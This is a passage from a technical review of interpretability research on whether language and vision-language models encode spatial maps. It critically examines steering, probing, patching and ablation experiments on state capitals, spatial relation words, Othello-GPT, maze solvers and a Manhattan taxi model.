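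Some states, including Nevada, Maine and Alaska, rarely worked as targets. Birardi and Paulo attribute this to the low probability the model gives those states' capitals even without steering. This explanation concerns how familiar the capital is, not how far apart the two states are.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also supports the intermediate step, without a swap. Its automated method found a group of features for the state in 97 of 100 such prompts. Setting the group to zero made the right capital less likely, and doubling it made the right capital more likely, even on prompts the model had first got wrong. In GPT-Neo, by contrast, supplying a city's true coordinates barely helped. The models and questions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with answers about regions depending on region features.

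If weakening the model's representation of the state made it answer with nearby places, its mistakes could be evidence of a map. *ADAG* (2026) reports the most likely answers for the Dallas prompt in Llama 3.1 8B after steering one cluster of neurons at a time. For most of the clusters it shows, the probability of "Austin" stayed above 90 per cent. For a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas", it was 52.7 per cent, followed by "Oklahoma" with 22.1 and "Atlanta" with 11.8. Oklahoma borders Texas, but Atlanta is over 1,000 kilometres from Dallas, and the capitals of Arkansas and Louisiana are much closer. These errors look more like a mixture of familiar capitals than an imprecise location, though one prompt isn't enough to be sure.

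*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes changing a model's answers about capitals, currencies and languages by ablating the features for one country and amplifying those for another. Some edits changed both the country and the kind of fact, so that a question about China's capital, for example, should yield Nigeria's language. When the new fact was a language, these double edits succeeded 93 per cent of the time on average across ten countries, but only half the time for China. Country features evidently work across different questions, as Marcus would want from a model of the world. But capitals, currencies and official languages are facts about countries that cannot be calculated from latitude.

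### Map position or region

The table compares the main experiments on what each edit changed and whether the output could reveal a position on a continuous map.

| Experiment | Value written in | Output | Evidence of a changed map position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, next word | Coordinates nearer to or further from the truth | Country name | Weak: accuracy collapsed, but the new answers are unknown |
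| Chen and colleagues, Tokyo | Buenos Aires's coordinates | Logits of a separate classifier | Partial: the logits shifted towards South America, but the answer was still Japan |
| Heinzerling and Inui | Graded doses along a longitude direction | Longitude in figures | Uncertain: the edit may have changed the size of a number |
| De Sabbata and colleagues | "Near" in place of a distance | Next-word probabilities | None: the town's own location stayed the same |
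| Lindsey and colleagues | California in place of Texas | State capital | None: the edit changed a named region |

The experiments that edited coordinates got weak or ambiguous results, while the one that produced a clear new answer edited a region. These results don't show that models lack a map, because the coordinate experiments used older models and directions taken from probes that later layers may not use. The patches in RAVEL made Llama-2 report another city's latitude fairly often, but each patch copied its value from a real city, so the result could reflect either a move across a map or a swap of one known place for another.

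A continuous edit with a predictable regional answer would be more informative. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) observe that most interventions have targeted discrete features, such as singular and plural, and offer a method for graded ones. They find a low-dimensional direction for the variable and edit the activation so that the variable takes a chosen value. They tested this on verb bias, which is how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another, and the edits systematically shifted the models' choice of structure.

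An experimenter could run the same test on the Dallas prompt, keeping the city's encoded longitude fixed and gradually raising its encoded latitude from 33 degrees. A line due north from Dallas enters Oklahoma at about 34 degrees, Kansas at 37, Nebraska at 40 and South Dakota at about 43. If the model converts coordinates into states, its answer should change from Austin to Oklahoma City, Topeka, Lincoln and Pierre at roughly those latitudes, and equally large edits in unrelated directions should not produce the same sequence. That result would be hard to explain without a map. If the model instead relies on a stored link between Dallas and Texas, it should keep answering "Austin" until the edit is large enough to damage the computation.

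## Left, right, above and below in text and images

With a sentence like "The mug is above the lamp", an edit doesn't have to overcome stored associations, as it does with Dallas, and the experimenter can reverse the arrangement. But the answer to the obvious question, "Where is the mug?", is the relation word itself, so the experimenter can't tell from the answer whether an edit changed the model's representation of where the mug is or only made that word more likely.

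### Steering towards a relation word

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) wrote sentences that place household objects in spatial relation to each other, using about 60 objects and six relations. They ran the sentences through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained linear probes on the activation at the last word. The probes identified the relation every time at each of the three layers they report. This is an easy test, because the relation word is in the sentence and attention can copy it to the words that follow.

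Tehenan and colleagues also compared the probes' directions with each other. If the model represents space as we do, the directions for "left" and "right" should be opposite. At layer 24 they nearly were, with a cosine of 0.96 (apparently after reversing one of the two). The cosine was 0.45 for "above" and "below", and only 0.11 for "in front" and "behind", which is almost perpendicular. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of vectors varies most, and kept three axes. In this reduced space all three pairs were almost exactly opposite, with cosines of at least 0.97.

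Projecting vectors onto the axes along which they differ most can make them look like opposites when they aren't. For example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are perpendicular, but they differ most along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, and their projections onto that axis are 0.71 and −0.71. This is less certain to happen with six vectors and three axes. Still, the directions for "in front" and "behind" can't go from perpendicular to opposite unless the projection discards a large part of both.

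For the steering experiment, Tehenan and colleagues converted the reduced directions back into full-length vectors. They asked the model where the object was and added one of these vectors at the final token of the prompt. They counted an answer as a success if it contained the correct relation word.

| Direction added | Matching answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
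| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

That makes 446 of 600, or 74.3 per cent. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is spread over several tokens. This can't be the main reason, because "behind" is a single word and steering it almost never worked. I suspect the reduced space is part of the cause, because it represents "behind" as roughly the reverse of "in front", while the probes on the full activations had found a largely separate direction for "behind".

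The position of the edit matters more than the failures. Attention only carries information forward, so a change at the last token cannot alter what the model stored earlier at "mug" or "lamp". It changes only the vector from which the model produces its answer. Any vector that raises the logit of "above" would score 100 out of 100 here, whether or not it is related to the mug's position.

The paper reports no random-vector control, and it doesn't give the rate at which the unedited model already named the target direction. Both would be useful, but neither would be decisive. General damage is unlikely to explain three perfect scores, because a damaged model would not keep naming the chosen one of six directions. The experiment still needs a question with a different answer word, such as where the lamp is.

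### Ablating features when the model is guessing

Having the model reply with a letter keeps the relation word out of the answer. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with three kinds of problem, each with four options in shuffled order. In the relational problems, the model read facts such as "D is behind C" and "B is left of A" and had to work out where E was relative to A. In the orientation problems, it started out facing a direction such as north and followed a list of turns. The movement problems gave a starting point in three dimensions and a series of shifts, rotations and reflections. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

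The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the range over English, Chinese and Arabic versions of 200 test problems each.

| Problem | Correct answers (per cent) | Best $R^2$ of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | 31.0 to 49.0 | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| Orientation | 26.0 to 28.0 | About 0 |
| Movement | 52.5 to 62.0 | 0.40 to 0.46 |

The model's accuracy on the orientation problems was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and no probe could decode the direction the model was supposed to be facing.

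An and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations and ranked the features by their estimated influence on the answer. They report that removing the top spatial features reduced accuracy by 29 per cent on orientation and 14.5 per cent on movement. They also report that removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect, but give no figure.

The orientation result is much the weaker of the two, though it sounds stronger. The 29 per cent fall must be relative, because a fall of 29 percentage points would be 58 of the 200 problems, and the model only got 52 to 56 right to begin with. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction training, got 46 to 49. A relative fall of 29 per cent from 52 to 56 is 15 or 16 problems.

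If the ablation was on the English problems, the score fell from 56 correct to about 40. Guessing would give 50 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so the intact model was one standard deviation above guessing and the ablated model was less than two below it. A model that lost all information about orientation should still score near 50, as would one that always chose "A", because the correct answers were spread evenly over the letters. The score of 40 is more likely to be due to chance than to the loss of a spatial ability that had shown up in neither the accuracy nor the probe results.

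The movement result is more informative, because accuracy started well above chance. On the English problems, the 14.5 per cent drop is 18 of the model's 124 correct answers if the figure is relative, or 29 problems if it is in percentage points. But An and colleagues found that many of the model's mistakes on this task were purely arithmetical. A feature that responds to a range of coordinates might be needed to add the numbers rather than to represent position, and removing it would then lower the score just as much.

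They also patched activations on the movement problems. They changed one step in a problem, for example from "move left" to "move right", and kept pairs whose final positions were 3 to 10 units apart. They then copied one layer's activations from the changed problem into the original. This shifted the answer towards the one for the changed problem, most strongly in layers 14 to 18 and hardly at all in the last layers. They don't report how often the top answer changed, or any patching results for the relational problems, where left and right were the actual subject.

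The patch had only a weak effect in the last layers, so it must have left out the last token, or at least most of the information held there. Patching every token at the final layer would have reproduced the other problem's answer exactly. By about layer 18, the relevant information had probably moved to the last token, where the patch did not replace it.

An and colleagues are more pessimistic. Their probes also lost accuracy in the final layers, and they infer that the model builds a representation of space but fails to preserve it for the answer. I don't think this follows, because the answer was a letter. Once the model has matched a position to option C, it can answer without the position, so a model that solved every problem could show the same decline.

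Probes on Llama-3-8B did about as well as those on Qwen, with an $R^2$ of up to 0.38 for relations and 0.39 for movement, but the model answered at most 4 per cent of the problems correctly. This is so far below guessing that the model was probably not replying in the required format. If so, its score doesn't show whether it uses the encoded spatial information.

### Links between objects or positions on a map

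Suppose a language model has read that Arl is west of Bem and that Bem is west of Cax. It could give each place a coordinate as it reads, say 0, 1 and 2, and compare the coordinates to answer questions. Or it could store the two statements separately and combine them only when asked about Arl and Cax. Tehenan and colleagues describe their result as a model of three-dimensional space, but each of their sentences states only one relation, which makes it hard to tell these two possibilities apart.

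*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) describes patching experiments designed to separate them. The experiments tested 11 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters in 14 settings. Most of the detailed results are for family trees ("Alice has daughter Beth"), but the settings also include east and west, north and south, and ahead and behind. The models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually work out the unstated relation, even between made-up names.

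In every experiment, the model reads two statements about three names. The experimenters replace some of its activations for those statements, at every layer, with activations from another prompt. They then ask a question, and the model computes its answer normally. Because the edit comes before the question, they can test the same edited state with many different questions.

One experiment, which used family relations, replaced the activations at a single name. In an equivalent with places, one prompt would put Bem east of Arl and west of Cax, and another would say that Dov is west of Eld and Eld is west of Fip. The experimenter would copy the activations at "Eld" over those at the first mention of "Bem". If the activation at a name holds a complete fact, such as "east of Dov", the model should then place Eld east of Dov. In the family version, the models instead treated the new name as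 having the old one's place in the whole structure, which here would put Eld east of Arl and west of Cax. So the activation at a name seems to combine an identity with a role that doesn't depend on who fills it.

The two parts also add up like vectors. Qin and colleagues recorded the same name in the first role and in the last, and subtracted one activation from the other to cancel the identity:

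$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \mathbf{a}(\text{name}, \text{last role}) - \mathbf{a}(\text{name}, \text{first role})$$

They added $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the first name in a new prompt and subtracted it from the last. In most settings and models, the answers then changed as if those two had swapped places. This is much better evidence of a changed arrangement than the steering at the last token, because the edit was made at the names, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ came from a prompt with other names, and the answers to several questions changed in a consistent way.

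The test for coordinates used a second prompt that reversed only the first relation. In the place version, it says that Arl is east of Bem and Bem is west of Cax. With Arl at 0, Bem would be at −1 and Cax at 0. The experimenter copied the second relation and the activation for Cax into the original prompt, where Cax had been at 2. A model that uses coordinates would now put Cax at the same longitude as Arl. A model that stores links would still put Cax east of Arl, because "Bem is west of Cax" is true in both prompts.

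The models mostly behaved as if they stored links, but there were exceptions. When Qin and colleagues exchanged the two family-tree prompts, Gemma-3-27B answered some questions according to the copied history and others according to the original, all from the same edited activations. Both kinds of information may be present, and nobody knows what determines which one the model uses.

The test is less decisive for compass directions than for families. The reversed prompt doesn't include the distances between the places, so Cax could be on either side of Arl, and the correct answer is "unknown". Qin and colleagues note that their models don't reliably give that answer in such comparisons. If the prompt included distances, such as "Arl is two miles west of Bem", the coordinate hypothesis would predict a definite answer.

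In their last experiment, Qin and colleagues found that an edit can make a model's answers contradict each other. Attention retrieves information through keys, which determine when later tokens find an item, and values, which determine what those tokens get from it. In the family setting, the researchers replaced the values that supply Alice's name with those for Daisy. The model then answered that Beth's mother was Daisy but still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth, and no family tree fits both answers. Steering a spatial relation could similarly make a model say that the lamp is below the mug without making it say that the mug is above the lamp, so testing only one direction would miss the contradiction.

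The names were also stored redundantly. In Gemma-3-27B, name information in about 200 keys and values, roughly 1 per cent of the total, was enough to answer the questions. At some stages of the search, however, the keys and values that had been stripped out were also enough, so the small set was not necessary.

### Positions attached to the words for objects

Models that accept images have to connect a place in the picture with a word in the question. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* that the models do this by adding a "spatial ID", a vector for the object's position, to the activation at the object's name.

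To find where the information goes, they gave a model a photograph and its mirror image with the same question, such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" They copied activations from the mirrored run into the original and measured how much of the change in the answer the copy produced:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{mirrored}}}$$

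Here $P$ is the probability of the correct word for the original photograph. If $P$ is 0.9 for the original, 0.1 for the mirror image and 0.5 after the patch, the shift is 0.5. Patching the image worked only in early layers, while patching all the words of the question worked from the middle layers on. Patching only "dog" and "cat" had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers, which suggests that information about position passes through the object's name before it reaches the answer.

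In the control, the photograph was recoloured instead of mirrored. The shifts were erratic, ranging from about −20 to 20. This is less reassuring than it seems because recolouring barely changes the answer, so the denominator of the shift is close to zero. If recolouring lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.89, a patch that brings it to 0.85 has a shift of 5. A plain difference in probability would be easier to interpret.

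To extract the spatial IDs, Kang and colleagues pasted rendered objects onto backgrounds in each cell of a four-by-four grid, making 86,400 images. They then subtracted each object's average activation over all the cells from its activation in each cell. Suppose the activation at "cup" is $(4, 1)$ when the cup is on the left and $(4, -1)$ when it is on the right, while "dog" gives $(7, 1.2)$ and $(7, -0.8)$. Subtracting the averages, $(4, 0)$ and $(7, 0.2)$, leaves $(0, 1)$ for left and $(0, -1)$ for right for both words. Averaging each cell's remainders over many objects gives that cell's ID.

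They also sketch why a model would have such vectors. Let the vector for image patch $p$ be $\mathbf{s} + P\,\boldsymbol{\psi}(p)$, where $\mathbf{s}$ is what the patch shows and $\boldsymbol{\psi}(p)$ is a code for where it is. Attention at the word "cup" picks out the patch with the cup and adds it to the word's activation after multiplying by a fixed matrix $W$. When we subtract the average over positions, the content $W\mathbf{s}$ cancels:

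$$\boldsymbol{\Delta}(p) \approx W P\,\big(\boldsymbol{\psi}(p) - \bar{\boldsymbol{\psi}}\big)$$

The remainder depends only on position. A rank-three linear fit from the position codes to the measured IDs explained at least 85 per cent of the variance. This agrees with the sketch, though Kang and colleagues expect the real mechanism to be messier.

### How much of the steering effect is spatial

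Kang and colleagues tested steering on ordinary photographs, using 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They added the ID for the wrong side to the object's name and subtracted the ID for the mirrored cell. In the median model, this reversed which of two opposite words was more probable in 64.6 per cent of cases. Noise vectors of the same length as the IDs did so in 29.5 per cent.

The gap is large, but the noise figure is also large because the edit is so strong. Each ID was scaled to five times the length of the activation it was added to. Kang and colleagues write that subtracting the opposing ID readjusts the length, but if the IDs for left and right are nearly opposite, the subtraction makes the edit longer, up to ten times the length of the original activation. The resulting activation would be far outside the range the model normally produces, and little of the information about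 the word "dog" would remain after the next normalising step.

If the edit only erased the object's position, a model that had been right most of the time would have to guess between the two possible answers, and about half its answers would flip. The median of 64.6 per cent is only moderately higher. Adding random vectors is a poor test of erasure, because they may leave the original position readable. Subtracting the object's own ID without adding another would show how many answers flip from erasure alone.

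A few other results are more convincing than the headline figure. For example, Kang and colleagues gave a bottle in one photograph the ID for left and a plant the ID for right, and the model's wrong answer became correct. If the IDs only promoted the words "left" and "right", the two edits should have roughly cancelled out.

Kang and colleagues also asked the model about distance. When the other object was on the left of the picture, moving the subject's ID to the right made "far" more likely and "near" less likely. When the other object was on the right, the same move had the opposite effect. Only the picture differed between the two cases, so the edit can't simply have been promoting a particular word. In a third test, moving an object's ID towards the space between two others made the model more likely to agree that it was between them. They present these effects as graphs of changing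 log probabilities, so it isn't clear how often the final answer changed, but the pattern is what we would expect if the model were comparing positions.

### The wrong axis and the wrong word

If the IDs encode position, a horizontal edit should not change a model's answers about "above" and "below". Kang and colleagues checked this in LLaVA, an open image model. Moving an ID sideways did not affect the model's vertical answers, and moving it up or down did not affect its answers about left and right. This is a stricter test than adding noise, since a vertical ID also encodes a position and has a similar length. They call the check preliminary, and the result may not hold for the other ten models. In some of those, the horizontal and vertical directions were highly correlated, so a sideways edit would also be partly a vertical one.

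Depth failed the same kind of check. In LLaVA, the IDs that made "above" more likely also made "in front" more likely. If the model inferred depth from height in the picture, they should have made "in front" less likely, since things further away on the ground usually appear higher up. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model has no separate representation of depth and falls back on the two dimensions of the image. Tehenan and colleagues also had their worst results with "in front" and "behind", in a text-only model. The two failures may be unrelated, but left and right are probably the best starting point for a clean test.

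In the other control, Kang and colleagues added the objects' IDs to the words "left" and "right" in the question instead of to the object's name. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Model | Edit at the object's name | Edit at "left" and "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3B | 81.2 | 48.5 |
| Qwen, 7B | 72.4 | 48.0 |
| LLaVA, 7B | 46.3 | 26.2 |
| LLaVA, 13B | 48.3 | 15.3 |

The edit worked better at the object's name than at the wrong words in every model, but in the two Qwen models it still reversed nearly half the answers at the wrong words. Kang and colleagues think that attention spreads position from the object's name to neighbouring words. That is plausible, but an edit of this size at "left" and "right" could also disrupt how the model processes the two options. The paper gives no noise result for those words, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

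The table also shows that the LLaVA models changed fewer than half their answers even when the edit was in the right place. Erasing the position could change as many, so the evidence for spatial IDs in these models comes from the graded effects and the wrong-axis check.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether the IDs matter for questions that aren't about space. They took pairs of images in which two objects stayed in place but swapped colours, and asked the model for the colour of one of them. Copying the activation at the object's name from one run to the other had no effect. Copying the activations at the colour words in the middle layers changed the answer. They infer that each colour word carries the ID of the place where that colour appears, and that the model matches this ID with the object's. But they copied whole activations, and the activation at "red" could equally carry the information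 that the backpack is red, without its position. Copying only the part along the ID directions would distinguish the two explanations.

### When the encoded position and the answer disagree

A model may answer wrongly because it encoded the wrong position, or because it encoded the right position but failed to use it. Kang and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes in LLaVA-1.5 7B and an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which both made enough mistakes to study. For each photograph, they read off the positions encoded at the two object names and compared them with the true positions.

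When the models answered wrongly, the encoded positions tended to be wrong in the same direction. This counts against the idea that the models encode positions correctly and lose the information later. Because this is only a correlation, Kang and colleagues then inserted the correct IDs to see whether the answers improved. On their artificial images, inserting them at layer 1 raised LLaVA's accuracy by 13.4 per cent over its baseline. The Llama model, which had less room for improvement, gained about 1 per cent, in the middle layers.

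They take the LLaVA result as confirmation that the fault lies in the part of the model that processes the image. However, it is puzzling that inserting the IDs helped in the early layers but had little effect in the middle and later ones. The IDs came from layer 12, where Kang and colleagues had found that LLaVA carries position information. If wrong IDs in the middle layers were causing the mistakes, correct ones should have helped most there. Perhaps the early insertion helped in a different way, by changing what the word attended to in the image.

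The 13.4 per cent is still more interesting than the larger steering figures, because damage can make a model answer wrongly, or even change its choice between two words, but is unlikely to make it more accurate overall. Supplying a city's true coordinates corrected almost nothing in GPT-Neo. Here the correct position did help, at least in the model with more mistakes to correct.

Kang and colleagues also tried to improve the encoding through training. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on artificial images, with and without an extra penalty for wrong IDs at one layer. After 3,200 steps, the model was right on 91 per cent of the test photographs with the penalty and 85 per cent without it. The penalty may have improved the answers by improving how the model encoded positions, but it also supplied extra information about where every object was, which might have helped at any layer.

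### Questions that separate a changed layout from a changed word

In a hypothetical photograph, a cup, a plate and a vase stand in a row from left to right. An experimenter edits the activation at "cup" so that it encodes a position just to the right of the vase. If the edit changes the layout the model uses, the order in that layout becomes plate, vase, cup, but if it only makes the word "right" more likely, the order stays the same.

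| Question | Original answer | Layout changed | "Right" promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cup left or right of the plate? | Left | Right | Right |
| Is the plate left or right of the cup? | Right | Left | Right |
| Which object is in the middle? | Plate | Vase | Plate |
| Is the cup near the vase or far from it? | Far | Near | Far |
| Is the plate left or right of the vase? | Left | Left | Right |
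| Is the cup higher or lower than the plate? | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Tehenan and colleagues asked only the kind of question in the top row, which can't distinguish the two explanations. The questions in the next three rows can, because the new layout requires an answer that promoting the word would not produce. Kang and colleagues asked about distance and about being between two objects, so those results are stronger evidence than their 64.6 per cent figure. The reversed question in the second row also detects the one-way changes that Qin and colleagues produced, in which a model revises one answer but not its converse.

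The fifth row should stay the same if only the cup has moved, and the last row is the wrong-axis control. Random changes in either would point to general damage. Coding the answers as letters, as An and colleagues did, also helps protect against word promotion, provided the model can do the task well enough for a change in its score to be informative.

The edit also has to be in the right place. An edit at the final token can only affect the answer in progress. If the edit is at the object's name, before the question, the same edited state has to work for every row of the table. In a text prompt, the edit has to be at the second name in the sentence or later, because the model hasn't yet read the relation when it processes the first.

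These four studies edited directions, autoencoder features or whole activations, but the same questions could be used to test neurons. An experimenter could select the neurons whose output weights lie closest to the horizontal ID direction, in layers up to those where object names matter. The experimenter would then replace their activations at the word "cup" with the values from a photograph where the cup is on the other side. The control would be an equal number of random neurons, matched as in the latitude design. If the chosen neurons carry the cup's position, the answers in the first four rows should change together.

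## Positions tracked along a route, on a board or in a line of text

"Near" and "far" have no exact boundary, so an experimenter who changes a model's representation of where a cup is can predict the new answer only roughly. Changes to a position in a game or on a street grid are easier to score, because the rules determine the legal moves and a short program can list them for whatever position the experimenter writes into the activations. Most of the models in these experiments are small transformers that predict the next token, as language models do, but were trained only on sequences of moves, not ordinary text.

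### Editing one square of an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and one the player already has. Suppose a row begins black, white, empty, and it is black's turn. Black can play on the third square, because this traps the white disc. If the second disc were black, the same move would trap nothing in that part of the row. So changing the colour of one disc can change the list of legal moves, and the new list is easy to compute.

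Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They gave it only the list of squares played, not the rules or the shape of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time. When they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the rate rose only to 0.02 per cent, so memorised games can't explain the result.

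A probe with one hidden layer classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained copy of the model. To change a square, Li and colleagues adjusted the activation vector by gradient descent until the probe classified the square as the colour they wanted. They did this at the token for the latest move, from the fourth layer onward, because attention keeps bringing in information from earlier tokens, which the edit does not change. In one example, the disc's original colour returned in the layer after the first edit, and the change lasted only after they repeated it in later layers.

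They scored each edit against the moves that would be legal on the edited board. If $N$ moves were legal, they took the model's $N$ most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. In 1,000 test cases with positions that can arise in a real game, the average fell from 2.68 errors with unedited activations to 0.12 with the edit. In another 1,000 cases with positions that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

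Both lists have the same length, so every illegal move takes the place of a legal one and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at least 94 per cent of the edits produced a perfect list. The score also tests specificity, because moves that don't depend on the edited square have to stay on the list. An edit that damaged the model or only promoted one move would score badly.

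Li and colleagues had much less success with linear probes, whose error never fell below 20 per cent. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) traced this to the labels. The model encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a direction for "black" would have to reverse with every move. With the new labels, a linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75 per cent for black and white.

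Nanda and colleagues could then make the edit by adding the direction for the state they wanted to the residual stream at each layer. The average number of errors was 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. The first linear probes had not found these directions.

These edits show that changing the encoded board is enough to redirect the model's moves, but not that the model always needs the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account as two steps, in which the model updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found exceptions. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete, correct board, and this became more common towards the end. Late in the game most empty squares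 may be legal, so the model might manage with a simpler rule. But when they edited the board in 1,000 end games, the model still averaged only 0.112 errors. The model may use both methods at once, and ablating the board in end games would show how well it does with the simpler rule alone.

### Adding and removing connections in a maze

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) edited the layout of a maze instead of the state of a board. Each prompt lists the pairs of neighbouring cells with an opening between them, with a semicolon after each pair, then gives a start and a target. The model has to write out the path. The mazes have no loops, so only one path is correct.

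Spies and colleagues studied two six-layer transformers, nicknamed Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes respectively. The models differ mainly in how they encode a token's position in the prompt. In both, attention in the first layer gathers information about the two cells of a connection at the semicolon that follows. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the activations there and looked for features that indicate whether a particular connection exists. Terry has one such feature for each connection, while Stan uses two, one specific to the connection and one shared by all connections.

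To add a connection, the researchers set its feature to the highest value they had observed, at every semicolon, and checked whether the model's path used the new opening. To remove one, they set its feature to zero in a maze that contained an extra connection. Adding connections was more effective than removing them. In Stan, adding worked in 35 per cent of cases and removing never worked.

Stan's complete failure is not evidence about its features, however, because the extra connection made the prompt longer than any in its training data, and Stan can't solve mazes with prompts that long even without an edit. Stan could sometimes use an extra connection when Spies and colleagues switched it on internally, even though it failed when the same connection was in the text. Its problem was evidently the longer prompt rather than the more open maze.

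That explanation does not apply to Terry. Spies and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. But setting the feature to zero clears the connection only from the semicolons. The tokens for its two cells are still in the prompt, and later layers may be able to read the connection from them. An edit that adds a connection has to create only one copy that the model will use, while an edit that removes one has to deal with every copy, as with the redundant latitude neurons.

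### Coordinates and a compass in one model of Manhattan

In the Manhattan study (published in September 2026), Beckmann and colleagues examined a 48-layer transformer trained on random taxi rides. They could decode one spatial variable almost perfectly but did not show that the model uses it. They did show that the model uses a second spatial variable.

The first is the location of an intersection. They averaged the model's activations over visits to each intersection, subtracted the overall average, and fitted a ridge regression from the resulting vectors to latitude and longitude. On the 20 per cent of intersections they had held out, the regression reached an $R^2$ of 0.988 for both coordinates at layer 6. In an untrained network of the same design, it still reached 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, presumably because rides through neighbouring intersections tend to have similar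 origins and destinations in the prompt.

Beckmann and colleagues show that the model uses the identity of the intersection, though they state that they have not shown that it exploits this spatial layout. For the test, they chose two intersections that were each one move from the same goal, but in different directions. When the taxi reached the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's vector from the activation and added the vector for the second. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that leads from the second intersection to the goal. It did so in 8 per cent of cases when they used vectors from random intersections, and never without an edit.

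Like the swap of Texas for California, this doesn't show whether the model uses coordinates, because a list of intersections and their exits could produce the same result. Linear probes also worked poorly for steering here. They identified the current intersection 98.1 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the averaged vectors (99.7 per cent), but steering along their directions succeeded in at most 59 per cent of cases.

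The variable with demonstrated use is the direction from the taxi to its destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call the goal compass. To find it, they first subtracted each intersection's average activation, so that what remained depended less on where the taxi was. They then sorted the activations into 16 groups by the true bearing $\theta_b$ of the goal, took the average $\boldsymbol{\mu}_b$ of each group, and combined the averages into two axes:

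$$\mathbf{v}_{\cos} = \sum_{b=1}^{16} \cos(\theta_b)\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_b \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\sin} = \sum_{b=1}^{16} \sin(\theta_b)\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_b$$

With only four groups, the first axis would be the average for north minus the average for south, and the second would be east minus west. An activation's projections onto the two axes give an angle, so equal positive projections would mean north-east. At layer 16, this angle differed from the true bearing by a median of 18.1 degrees on new rides. The compass is much less accurate than the coordinates by that standard.

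To steer the model, they removed the activation's component in this plane and added one pointing in a direction they chose. They repeated this at each of up to 12 moves, letting the model take its most probable legal move each time. Across 16 chosen directions, the taxi's overall heading differed from the chosen one by a median of 18.1 degrees, coincidentally the same figure as for decoding. The edit was large, with the added vector as long as the rest of the activation, but damage alone would not produce the chosen heading.

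They also ablated the compass by projecting out its plane at layer 18. The table gives the percentage of rides that reached the goal.

| Shortest distance to the goal (moves) | Intact | Compass removed | Random plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| 7–11 | 100 | 54 | 100 |
| 12–17 | 99 | 38 | 98 |
| 18–32 | 94 | 23 | 94 |

Without the compass, the taxi still followed the streets, with at least 99.5 per cent of its moves legal, but it usually failed to reach distant goals. The compass therefore passes all three tests. Changing it is enough to set the heading, reaching distant goals reliably depends on it, and the model can still make legal moves without it.

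I suspect that the model uses the coordinates, because there are about 20 million ordered pairs of intersections, and storing a bearing for each would take more capacity than comparing two locations. But the compass is not very precise, so the part of Manhattan each intersection is in might be enough to work out the bearing. An experimenter could test whether the model uses the coordinates by shifting only the encoded latitude in an early layer. If the goal is one kilometre due east and the edit moves the taxi's encoded position one kilometre south, the compass should turn to the north-east. If it still points east, the model is probably getting the bearing some other way.

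The study also shows that the model's output can be misleading. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained the model in 2024, had tried to reconstruct its map from its moves, but the result had so many impossible streets that they judged it very far from the real map. Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal moves to moments when the signal for the current position is weak and interference from other intersections overrides it. When they added the correct intersection's vector after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. This is good evidence that the model uses its encoded position and sometimes loses track of it.

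### A grid that the model has to work out from the prompt

The Manhattan model could learn one fixed map during training. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-2 Small on random walks through a four-by-four grid, written as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc", for example. The cells had new two-letter names in every sequence, so this model could not learn a fixed map. To predict the name of a cell the walk has already visited, the model has to use the directions to work out that the walk has returned there.

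A linear probe for a cell's two grid coordinates had an $R^2$ of 0.15 at layer 1, which rose to about 0.93 at layer 8 and then levelled off. The probe's directions for the two coordinates were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04.

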